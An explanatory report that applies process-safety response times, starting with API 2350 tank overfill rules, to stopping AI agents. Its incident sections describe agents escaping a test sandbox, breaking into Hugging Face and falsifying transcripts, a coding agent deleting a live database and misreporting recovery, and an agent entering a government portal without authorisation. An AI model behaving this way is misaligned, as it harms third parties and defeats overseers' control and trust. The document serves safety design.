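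### Default times when nobody has measured

If a site has not calculated its response time, API 2350 imposes a default that depends on the tank's instruments. The defaults below come from *The Complete Guide to API 2350, 5th Ed*, published in August 2021 by Emerson, which makes tank gauges. The last two columns show these defaults applied to the example tank.

| Category | Instruments | Staff on site during filling | Default time | Height | Volume |
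| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No automatic gauge | Continuously in the first and last hour, hourly checks between | 60 min | 1.41 m | 1,000 m³ |
| 1 | A gauge with a display at the tank | Same as category 0 | 45 min | 1.06 m | 750 m³ |
| 2 | A gauge that sends its level and alarm to a control centre | First and last 30 minutes | 30 min | 0.71 m | 500 m³ |
| 3 | Same as category 2, plus an independent high-high alarm | None required | 15 min | 0.35 m | 250 m³ |

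The default response time is longer when operators have worse information about the tank's level. In category 0, safety rules may forbid measuring the level by hand during filling or for 30 minutes afterwards. The only protection against an overfill is then to order less liquid than the tank has room for.

In category 2, a stuck gauge also disables the alarm, as happened at Buncefield, and more response time does not make up for that. Emerson advises owners to use this category only if the gauge very rarely fails.

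Upgrading the example tank's instruments from category 1 to category 3 would free 500 cubic metres of storage, nearly 5 percent of its capacity. In a depot with 20 such tanks, the gain would be 10,000 cubic metres, almost the volume of another tank. Emerson recommends category 3 equipment for every tank because it usually costs little more. The company profits from that advice, but the extra capacity justifies the upgrade wherever storage is scarce.

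A site may use a response time shorter than the default only after validating its actual response time. This gives owners a financial reason to measure how fast their operators respond. If the measured time is longer than the default, the site should use the measured time.

### Three inches or three feet

The fifth edition of API 2350 dates from September 2020, and the institute reconfirmed it in November 2025. It has some legal force in the United States because the pipeline safety regulator incorporated all or part of it into its regulations in April 2024, according to a NIST record of standards cited in federal rules. Process Worldwide reports that the fifth edition introduced category 0, so a summary that lists only three categories probably describes an earlier edition.

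The guides disagree about the smallest gap that owners may leave between two levels:

| Source | Edition | Minimum gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing Magazine | Fourth | 5 minutes or 75 mm, whichever is greater |
| Emerson's guide | Fifth | 3 inches |
| Process Worldwide | Fifth | 75 mm (3 inches) |
| Emerson's magazine article | Fifth | 3′ (3 feet) |

Richard Ireland of Emerson gave the last figure in *Tank Storage Magazine* in November 2021. It is almost certainly a misprint, with the mark for feet (') in place of the mark for inches ("), since Emerson's own guide had spelled out "three (3) inch" three months earlier. Three feet would also keep the 15-minute and 30-minute defaults from ever determining where the alarm goes, because the example tank takes 39 minutes to fill by that much.

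The sources for the three-inch figure are not all independent, because the Process Worldwide article shares several passages almost word for word with Emerson's guide. The Processing Magazine text came from Magnetrol, a different instrument maker, but covers the older edition. Still, an owner who followed the magazine article would leave 646 cubic metres of the example tank empty instead of 54.

It is less clear whether the fourth edition's five-minute minimum still applies. The two fifth-edition sources that give three inches do not mention it.

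### Adding an automatic valve

Suppose the owner of the example tank installs an AOPS that stops the flow in 2 minutes. During that time 33 cubic metres enter and the level rises 47 millimetres. This is less than the three-inch minimum, so the gap has to be 76 millimetres, which holds 54 cubic metres and takes 3.2 minutes to fill. If the five-minute minimum still applied, the gap would have to hold 83 cubic metres.

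Installing the valve does not by itself free any space. In Emerson's table of defaults, the operator's time ends when the liquid reaches the AOPS level, if there is one, so the two gaps add up:

| Arrangement | Time for the operator | Space from alarm to critical high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category 1, no automatic valve | 45 min | 750 m³ |
| Category 2, no automatic valve | 30 min | 500 m³ |
| Category 3, no automatic valve | 15 min | 250 m³ |
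| Category 3 with automatic valve | 15 min | 304 m³ |
| Category 3 with automatic valve and a validated 5-minute response | 5 min | 137 m³ |

The guide is not entirely consistent here, because it also allows the AOPS and the high-high alarm to share a level. Sharing a level would reduce the space to 54 cubic metres but leave the operator no time to prevent a trip.

If the operator responds late, the valve normally stops the delivery before the tank overflows. The owner may therefore accept giving the operator less time to respond, such as the 5 minutes in the last row.

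Cutting the allowed response time from 15 minutes to 5 frees 167 cubic metres but makes overflows more likely. Five minutes was the mean response time in the chemical plant drills, so roughly half of similar responses might miss that limit. Suppose the high-high alarm sounds once a year and the valve fails on 1 percent of demands. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years if operators miss one alarm in ten, and about once in 200 years if they miss half. The owner has to decide whether the extra capacity is worth five times as many overflows.

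### Calculating a site's own response time

The response time for a tank runs from the high-high alarm until liquid stops flowing in. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, by the Process Safety Leadership Group of industry, regulators and trade unions, recommends walking through the physical steps with the operators. This gives a minimum time, and the site then has to add time for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. It warns that operators may hesitate if they could face criticism for stopping a delivery.

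The table shows how the total might look for the example tank, with invented times apart from the 5 minutes that Bridges and colleagues allow for a simple decision:

| Step | Hand valve at the tank | Remote valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alarm | 1 min | 1 min |
| Choose a response | 5 min | 5 min |
| Reach an outside operator by radio | 1 min | none |
| Put on protective equipment and travel to the valve | 5 min | none |
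| Close the valve | 3 min | 2 min |
| Safety margin | 5 min | 2 min |
| Total | 20 min | 10 min |
| Space needed | 333 m³ | 167 m³ |

With the hand valve, the site must allow more than the 15-minute default even if the tank has category 3 instruments. The remote valve halves the space required, although operators still need the same time to decide what to do.

The safety margin has to cover problems that a walk-through won't reveal, such as a busy radio channel or a valve that is hard to turn in gloves, and it should allow for the operator's first action failing. The Leadership Group tells sites to size the top gap on the assumption that the response to an earlier alarm has already failed, perhaps because someone closed the wrong valve. The operator may then have to find a more distant, rarely used valve. If a person has to do this, the top gap may need to be the largest.

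The tank that fills fastest may need less response time than a slower one, for example if it has a remote valve and the slower tank has a hand valve at the far end of the site. A site can calculate a time for each tank or use the longest time for all. In one of the group's examples, a company timed emergency exercises and adopted a conservative 10 minutes for every tank. A single figure is easier for staff to remember, but it wastes space in tanks they can shut off quickly.

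The valve's closing time also counts, and designers may have to lengthen it to prevent water hammer in the pipeline. If the example tank's valve takes 4 minutes to close, the safest assumption is full flow throughout, which adds 67 cubic metres. The true amount is smaller, but not necessarily half as much.

If a depot can stop a pipeline delivery only by telephoning the supplier, its response time includes the wait for an answer, the supplier's decision and the time to stop the pumps. If these steps add 10 minutes, the example tank needs another 167 cubic metres of space. The supplier may also be slow to answer when something has gone wrong.

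The Buncefield investigators recommended removing this dependence. The receiving site should be able to stop or divert a delivery without a remote third party, even if communications fail. The supplier still needs to be ready for a sudden stop, so the depot and the pipeline company have to agree on how the system will work. Emerson describes the conflict between them with the question "Where do you want the incident to occur?" Each would rather have a spill happen in the other's part of the system.

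### Britain's rule for large petrol tanks

The British guidance covers upright, above-ground petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high and a filling rate above 100 cubic metres an hour. It calls for every such tank, including existing ones, to have an overfill prevention system that meets at least SIL 1. The system should preferably be automatic and be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. It may shut off the supply or divert it to another tank.

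A site that follows this guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, though the guidance itself is not law. An owner may use alternative measures if an automatic system on an existing tank would create more serious risks elsewhere. The owner must then show that these measures reduce risk as much as an automatic system would, and the measures must still include a SIL 1 system. An operator can be part of that system, but the Leadership Group thinks a system with an operator is unlikely to rate above SIL 1.

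The group sets levels much as API 2350 does. Two of its worked examples show how much space a trip can save:

| | Tank with a trip | Tank without a trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling rate | 1,200 m³ an hour | 1,100 m³ an hour |
| High-high level to overfill level | 2 min, 0.08 m | 10 min, 0.4 m |
| High alarm to high-high level | 5 min, 0.2 m | 10 min, 0.4 m |
| Normal fill level to high alarm | 5 min, 0.2 m | 10 min, 0.4 m |
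| Total | 240 m³ | about 550 m³ |

The trip accounts for only part of the saving, because the first tank also has shorter times for its two lower gaps, which depend on ordinary operation and on people.

The 2 minutes for the trip look optimistic because they include the time to close a second valve from the control room if the automatic one fails. Two minutes may be plenty for the automatic valve, but an operator has to notice that it has failed before closing the other. If that took 7 minutes in all, about 100 cubic metres would enter after the liquid reached the overfill level. It would be safer to size the gap for the trip alone, without relying on the second valve, or to allow the operator a realistic time.

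These examples first appeared in a 2007 report, two years before the current guidance. If the tank without a trip held petrol, its owner would now have to add an automatic system or justify an alternative.

For automatic systems, the guidance also recommends a sensor that measures the level continuously rather than a simple switch, because its reading can be compared with the tank gauge. An alarm when the two disagree would reveal a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield. The guidance accepts stopping a pump instead of closing a valve only if gravity won't keep liquid flowing through the pump at a dangerous rate. One valve can protect a group of tanks if any tank's sensor can close it, but then a single false reading stops deliveries to the whole group.

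Staff should not override the system while a tank is filling, and the site needs a separate button to stop the delivery by hand. Tests should cover everything from the sensor to the valve, with real liquid at the sensor where practical. API 2350 requires at least one test a year of everything involved in stopping a delivery, unless the owner can justify a longer interval.

### The case for each approach

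An automatic overfill system can itself cause a spill, because water hammer can burst the pipeline or tear a hose from a ship. A spill on water is generally worse than one inside a depot. Smith's *Prevention of Overfill for Atmospheric Storage Tanks* also warns that a poorly engineered system can damage equipment and pipes. Careful design can control this risk, but it requires data about the whole pipeline, which may belong to someone else.

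Many of the tanks that API 2350 covers would also gain little from automation. The standard applies to tanks as small as 5,000 litres and to diesel as well as petrol, although diesel is unlikely to form a large vapour cloud. When a tank fills slowly, response time also takes up little of its capacity. If the example tank received 100 cubic metres an hour, even the minimum gap of three inches would take 32 minutes to fill, and an hour of response time would need only 100 cubic metres of space.

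Cost is another objection. Ireland says that most facilities cannot afford SIL-rated equipment and would do better to improve their procedures. He gives no prices, so it is hard to compare the equipment's cost with the cost of a major fire or the value of the storage space that faster protection can free.

The main argument for the British approach is that extra space helps only if somebody responds. A 2012 conference paper by Pasquale Fanelli, of the automation company Invensys, discusses the guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Using typical LOPA figures for a control failure and an operator's response to an alarm, Fanelli calculates that a tank without a trip overflows about once in 100 years, so a depot with 20 tanks has an overflow about every 5 years. Adding a trip that fails one time in 100 reduces the depot's rate to one overflow in 500 years.

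The case for an automatic trip is stronger when an operator's own mistake starts the overfill. The Leadership Group gives the example of a weekly task with a 1 percent chance of a particular error, or about one error every two years. Suppose the error sends petrol into a tank that is nearly full. The most cautious approach in the guidance, like that of Bridges and colleagues, then gives the operator no credit for responding to the alarm. If nobody else is on duty, only the trip remains. A trip at the weak end of SIL 1 fails one time in ten, so the tank would overflow about once in 19 years, compared with once every two years without a trip. Such a site would still need a better trip or fewer errors.

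The two approaches differ less than they first appear to, because the British guidance allows exceptions and, according to Smith, the fifth edition of API 2350 requires an automatic system if better instruments and supervision cannot reduce the risk enough. In practice, the owner of a large British petrol tank has to justify leaving out automatic protection, while under API 2350 the risk assessment has to show a need for it.

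This difference may have a large effect on what owners install. Emerson's 2021 guide describes automatic systems as still uncommon in tank filling. Perhaps most tanks don't need them, but owners also pay for the equipment, which gives them a reason to judge their operators reliable. For a large petrol tank that fills quickly from a pipeline, the British rule is the safer default, because the response time an owner claims for its staff may be wrong and an overflow can be catastrophic. For a small or slowly filled tank, a measured response time and an independent alarm may well be enough.

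The guides also disagree about how strict API 2350 is once an owner chooses automation. According to Emerson, a system at a new facility must comply with IEC 61511, while one at an existing facility may follow an annex to API 2350 instead. Smith says the standard allows either option and does not make IEC 61511 compulsory. Emerson expects a future edition to require at least SIL 2, but the 2020 edition sets no minimum. An owner designing a new system should check the standard itself, which costs about €130.

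## Incident records on how fast AI agents do harm and people stop them

An AI agent uses a language model to choose its actions and carries them out itself, for example by running commands or sending requests to websites. Harm from its mistakes can build over time because it acts in steps, and each step can give it access that makes the next one more harmful. To set a time limit for human responses, people need to know how long those steps take and how quickly people have intervened. Published incident records include some of these times, which range from under an hour to several months.

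### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading firms faced this problem before language models existed. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software sent orders that nobody intended. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, which the new type of order activated. When the market opened at 9:30, that server began sending faulty orders, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it.

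By then the firm held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and short sales together. They had grown by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit on the account that collected them within a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

From 8:01 an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the market opened, engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then began to send faulty orders too. Disconnecting the system before diagnosing the fault would probably have prevented most of the loss.

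Some mistakes happen too fast for people to stop them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze when the agent was supposed to change nothing. A single command can delete a database, and an alarm that sounds after the command has run is too late. Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. The useful protections against errors like this are a check before the command runs and a backup that the agent cannot reach. If the agent waits for the check, a slow answer only delays the work.

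### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Many of the test tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

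The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI, which includes a dated list of events, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
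| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents have gained unauthorised internet access, and an internal team notices some of it around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
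| 11 July | Agents extract internal data from Hugging Face, and about 11 hours later run commands there |
| 13 July | The last recorded action takes place at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert and begins stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

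The process safety time depends on which event counts as the failure. Hugging Face first lost data 46 days after 26 May, two weeks after the June alert and three days after the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face in May led to the July break-in, which favours the three-day figure. But the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had a shared message board and unauthorised internet access, so what it learned then may have contributed to the break-in.

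On 27 June the problem was the responders' judgement rather than their speed. They traced the alert to the test and found that agents were using a server as a message board, yet they let the run continue. On 5 July they acted quickly but closed only the routes they knew about, then restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

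Once the agents could communicate, their activity grew much like a runaway reaction. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, over 50 agents had found it and sent more than a thousand messages. In a blog post, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a general way to cheat the test within four hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Some of that growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July.

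In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' activity on one day was a poor guide to their activity on the next. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) counts 1,135 recorded actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

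Those hours fell on a weekend. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. About 2.4 days passed between the first loss of internal data and the last recorded action, and 94 percent of the agents' recorded actions came before Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

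It is unclear how much of the attack the defenders stopped. The last action came after the security team had cut network access, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. The 2.4 days may therefore partly reflect how long OpenAI allowed its agents to run.

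OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on its own systems, which continued while people investigated. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. After four hours they had full control of an underlying machine. Responders began to stop the runs an hour and a half later.

Even then, the shutdown was gradual. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The responders had to find everything that was running before they could be sure it had stopped, whereas a plant engineer already knows where the shutoff valve is.

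The evidence on OpenAI's response comes only from OpenAI, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that subject. Their own timeline is approximate because the transcripts did not give a time for each action and they had to reconstruct the times. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the material. Unlike the chemicals in a plant, agents can falsify the record of what happened. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases they found were small tests.

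### The Medicare portal

Nobody noticed a second OpenAI incident for weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to an online portal where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the files included patient records, in a statement carried in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

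Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Event (Australian eastern time) | Delay since the previous event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am: the agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the incident | up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails Services Australia | at least 29 days |
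| 11 September, 2:12 pm: staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
| 14 September: staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | 3 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. The 84 days run from then to the email.

None of these accounts describes anyone stopping the agent, so the run presumably ended by itself. As at Buncefield, more time would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to respond to. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had been blocked repeatedly at the portal. An alarm on those failed attempts might have given somebody a chance to intervene, although it was before dawn in Australia.

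The later delays matter because the agency could not repair the flaw until it read OpenAI's email, and anyone else who found the flaw before then could have used it. OpenAI had sent the email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI learned of the incident only through a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so incidents that cause no visible damage may go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them.

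### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents it analyzed. Perez drew these incidents from about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident independently, under rules he had fixed in advance.

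Perez asked what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. For deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores and similar harms, it was mostly legal authority, because nobody had a clear right to use the practical means of intervening that existed. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical means.

The 80 percent can't be read as a failure rate for human overseers because a database of harms, like accident reports, leaves out many of the errors that people stopped in time. The database also mixes running systems, such as vehicles and agents, which a person can halt, with finished products, such as deepfakes, which can keep circulating after the image generator is switched off. This mix may explain why Perez found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. Using two language models as coders catches some errors, but both may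 misread a report in the same way. The count also doesn't show how long each stop took, because it records only whether one happened.

Perez compares stopping an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI. Stopping a process plant abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut it down in sequence. Control of agentic AI is spread among the developer, the cloud provider, the user and others, so stopping it in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down one family of models, which supports this point.

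He also argues that a capable agent can work against its own stop, whereas a chemical reaction resists only through thermodynamics. The Hugging Face incident supports this in part. The agents defeated their containment controls, and the intruder rebuilt its access when defenders closed a path. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that tampered with their transcripts were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not the people supervising the test, so those cases are weaker evidence that agents will resist a human who tries to switch them off. A designer should still assume that an agent may disable a stop it can reach.

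Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, but that clause sets no time limit for the halt. IEC 61511, by contrast, requires designers to specify a response time for every safety function.

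### How long people take to respond

None of these records contains a good measurement of how long people take to answer an agent's request for approval. The nearest they come is three delays between a warning and a first useful action:

| Warning | First useful action | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight's system emails staff about an error | Knight stops the orders | about 2 h 15 min |
| A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |
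| OpenAI emails Services Australia | Staff find the email | 35 h 30 min |

All three times are far longer than the five-minute average in the chemical plant drills, but the comparison is unfair to the people involved because the drill operators knew they had to respond. Knight's staff and Services Australia did not, so they spent most of the delay detecting the problem. The published times for OpenAI do not separate noticing the alert from investigating it.

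Three delays are also far too few to estimate how often people would miss a given deadline, and they are probably longer than usual because prompt responses rarely lead to a published report. A company that runs agents could get better figures by logging when each request appeared, when a person first opened it and when they answered.

People do not always respond quickly, even when the danger is plain. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone present could have used.

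Since the July intrusion, OpenAI has set response targets for its staff. A notification should go out within 30 minutes of monitors finding something worrying in its models' reasoning or actions. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Together the limits allow an hour, which on 19 July would have meant pausing the agents about an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets.

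OpenAI has not published how often its staff meet these goals. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A page would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which the staff who investigated the June alert chose not to do. Letting the test continue would be harder under the new rule, because those staff knew the activity was real and would now be expected to pause it. When OpenAI published the targets in August, it was still building the equivalent of a trip, which would end a test if nobody answered the page.

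## Setting a human response budget for an AI agent

An engineer could calculate a human response budget for an AI agent much as a plant calculates an operator's maximum allowable response time (MART), by working back from the harm:

1. Define the harmful event as something a program can measure, such as the number of records sent to the wrong people.
2. Work out how soon the agent could cause it at top speed.
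3. Subtract the time it takes to stop the agent. This gives the point of no return, after which a stop would finish too late.
4. Subtract the time that passes before a monitor raises an alert. What remains is the human response budget.
5. Compare the budget with how long people actually take to respond. If they are too slow, make the stop automatic.

The IEC wrote its process safety standard for plants, so applying its logic to software is an inference rather than an established method.

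### An agent that sends out records

Suppose a company's agent starts sending customer records to the wrong recipients. The figures in this example are invented. The company decides that 5,000 misdirected records would be a serious harm. A monitor flags the fault at 600 records. Revoking the agent's access takes 2 minutes, and the agent keeps sending at full speed until that is done.

| | 200 records a minute | 2,000 records a minute |
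| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor raises the alert (600 records) | 3 min | 18 s |
| Last moment to start revoking access | 23 min | 30 s |
| Serious harm (5,000 records) | 25 min | 2 min 30 s |
| Time left for a person | 20 min | 12 s |

At the lower speed, a person has 20 minutes to notice the alert, decide what to do and start revoking access. At the higher speed, the person has 12 seconds, so the stop has to be automatic. The human response budget is a hundred times shorter when the agent is ten times faster, because revoking access takes 2 minutes at either speed.

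The automatic stop only just works. Another 4,000 records go out while it takes effect, which brings the total to 4,600.

Unlike a vessel rupture, which either happens or doesn't, the harm here grows with every record leaked. Even at 200 records a minute, an automatic stop would limit the leak to 1,000 records, while a person who used the full 20 minutes would let it reach 5,000. If a pause costs little, the company should pause the agent at the alert and let a person decide whether to resume. Waiting for a person before stopping the agent makes sense mainly where an unnecessary stop would be expensive, as in the steam system with the delayed trip.

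An agent's stopping time needs as much care as a valve's closing time. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, its connections to other services, and the servers it runs on. Halting the model may not stop the instructions it has already issued, so the company should measure the time until the last record leaves rather than until someone clicks "revoke".

*AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents in an agent's work and repairs the damage. Checking for an incident took a small share of the agent's running time, while containing the incident and restoring what the agent had changed typically took about as long as the agent's run. Only containment has to finish before serious harm occurs, so a company that also counts restoration as stopping time will underestimate its human response budget.

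The company also has to test its own staff, because published incident records contain little data on how long people take to answer an agent's alerts. It needs to find a response time that staff rarely exceed, including at 3 am on a Sunday. If staff answered 59 unannounced test alerts in a row, each within 20 minutes, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such responses would take longer than that.

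### When the stop has to be a separate device

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a general form of the time limit, using the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN:

detection + logic + communication + actuator + physical response < available time

Sakharov counts the available time from the initial fault, so the response time includes detection. For the agent at 2,000 records a minute, detection takes 18 seconds and revoking access takes 120, for a total of 138 of the 150 seconds available. He divides the response time by the available time to get a timing ratio, which here is 0.92. A ratio close to 1 leaves little room for error. If revoking access took 15 seconds longer than expected, the automatic stop would be too late.

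Some beam faults at the LHC become dangerous within one or a few turns of the ring, which is about 26.7 km around. A proton near the speed of light completes a turn in about 89 microseconds. Sakharov concludes that supervisory software cannot replace a dedicated hardware interlock (a device that blocks or reverses an operation when a safety condition fails) if the software needs more time than the fault allows. Slow faults do not need hardware that responds within microseconds.

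The same test can rule out some monitors for the records agent. Suppose a second language model reads the agent's log once a minute. At 2,000 records a minute, the count might pass 600 just after a reading, so the alert could come as late as 78 seconds after the agent starts sending. By the time the company had revoked access, 6,600 records would have gone out. A simple counter in the program that sends the records could trigger the stop at the 600th. The counter could be software, but it would have to work independently of the agent and the slower monitor. At 200 records a minute, the language model would be fast enough, because a one-minute delay would still leave a person 19 minutes to respond.

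Some faults leave too little time to detect them and act. For very fast failures while beam is entering or leaving the ring, the LHC relies on absorbers and collimators, which intercept the stray beam without detecting it first. If the records agent sends more than 2,200 records a minute, a two-minute revocation finishes too late even if it starts at the 600th record. Giving the agent access to only 4,000 records would be a passive protection, because it could not send 5,000 at any speed.

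Sakharov also explains what should happen when the protection itself fails. The LHC's beam needs a continuous permit, and a break in the permit signal counts as a refusal. A company could give its agent permission that expires after a few seconds unless the monitor renews it. If the monitor crashed, the agent would stop instead of running unwatched. This design may cause spurious trips, but the alternative is a monitor fault that stays hidden until the company needs the monitor.

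### Gaining time with a rate limit or a staging step

Designers can lengthen an agent's human response budget more easily than they can slow a chemical reaction. For the agent at 2,000 records a minute, the options compare as follows:

| Change | Time left for a person |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 s |
| Revoke access in 10 seconds instead of 2 minutes | 2 min 2 s |
| Limit the agent to 200 records a minute | 20 min |
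| Hold every record for 30 minutes before it leaves | 30 min 12 s |

The rate limit and the holding period give a person enough time to respond. A faster stop does not, although it helps the automatic trip a great deal.

The right rate limit depends on how fast people respond:

fastest rate = (5,000 − 600) ÷ (human response time + 2 minutes)

| Human response time | Fastest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes, the average in the chemical plant drills | 628 records a minute |
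| 20 minutes, the rule of thumb in the LOPA slides | 200 records a minute |
| 1 hour, OpenAI's combined targets for severe alerts | 70 records a minute |
| 5 h 34 min, OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 | 13 records a minute |

These rates leave no margin for slower responses. A legitimate job of 40,000 records would take 20 minutes at full speed, more than 3 hours at 200 records a minute, and 51 hours at 13. A company whose staff might take five hours to respond would do better to install an automatic stop than to slow its agent to 13 records a minute.

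The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together, since ten copies each sending 200 records a minute would together be as fast as the original. It should also be enforced where the agent cannot change it. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly proposes devices close to a robot's actuators that cap thrust and movement whatever commands the higher-level software sends. For the records agent, the program that sends the records should enforce the limit.

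With a staging step, the agent can run at full speed, but each record waits in an outbox for 30 minutes, and a person can cancel it until it leaves. If the monitor counts records as they enter the outbox, the alert still comes after 18 seconds, but the 5,000th record leaves 30 minutes later. A person who responds within 27 minutes 42 seconds can stop even the first record from leaving.

Two design mistakes would waste this extra time. The first is counting records as they leave the outbox, which would also delay the alert by half an hour, so the person would again have only 12 seconds. The second is revoking the agent's access without freezing the outbox, because the records already in it, 40,000 after 20 minutes, would still go out.

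The company also has to decide what the outbox does if nobody responds to an alert. By Sakharov's principle, it should hold the records, which causes some delay. Releasing them after 30 minutes would treat silence as approval.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a staging step for an agent that writes code and may be secretly working against its developers. The agent's code could reach a product before the developers detect this and remove the agent, so they hold all of its code until a review is complete. As a result, "the delay that counts is the pipeline's rather than a person's". If they find a problem later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since it was last known to be clean, remove it from every build and check it again. This remedy suits code better than records, because outsiders who have read a record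 will still know its contents after the company withdraws it.

### Proposals that borrow from functional safety

Several 2026 papers apply ideas from functional safety to AI agents, mostly in settings where the hazard is physical.

*OperAItor* (2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated chemical process with eleven interlocks. The agents cannot change the trip thresholds or override the interlocks' commands. The interlocks read the true state of the simulated process, so a faulty sensor can affect the control system without affecting them. Real plants don't have perfect measurements, so the simulation probably makes the interlocks look more reliable than they would be in practice. The paper also says that its protective responses did not come from a formal hazard study or a safety integrity level (SIL) determination. It shows how to separate agents from their trips, but it gives no evidence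 that the trip points would suit a real plant.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) has the closest match to process safety time. It applies the machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1 to a robot that works near people. The robot must be in a safe state before an approaching person reaches it, even if one component fails. A language model helps turn the standard into precise requirements during design, but a deterministic program makes the safety decisions while the robot runs. This avoids having to guarantee how quickly or correctly a language model would respond in an emergency.

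*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) is a position paper that argues for an architecture whose lowest layer checks each control command and changes an unsafe one to the nearest safe command before the machine carries it out. Any violation leads to corrective action or a safe stop. The paper lists adapting the limits during a task as an open problem.

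These papers support keeping the protective function simple and separate from the agent. They give weaker support for applying the time calculation to agents that handle records or send email. A robot's designer can measure its braking distance, and a "nearest safe command" has a clear meaning when the danger is a collision. It is less obvious how to correct an email sent to the wrong person.

### Where an agent differs from a plant

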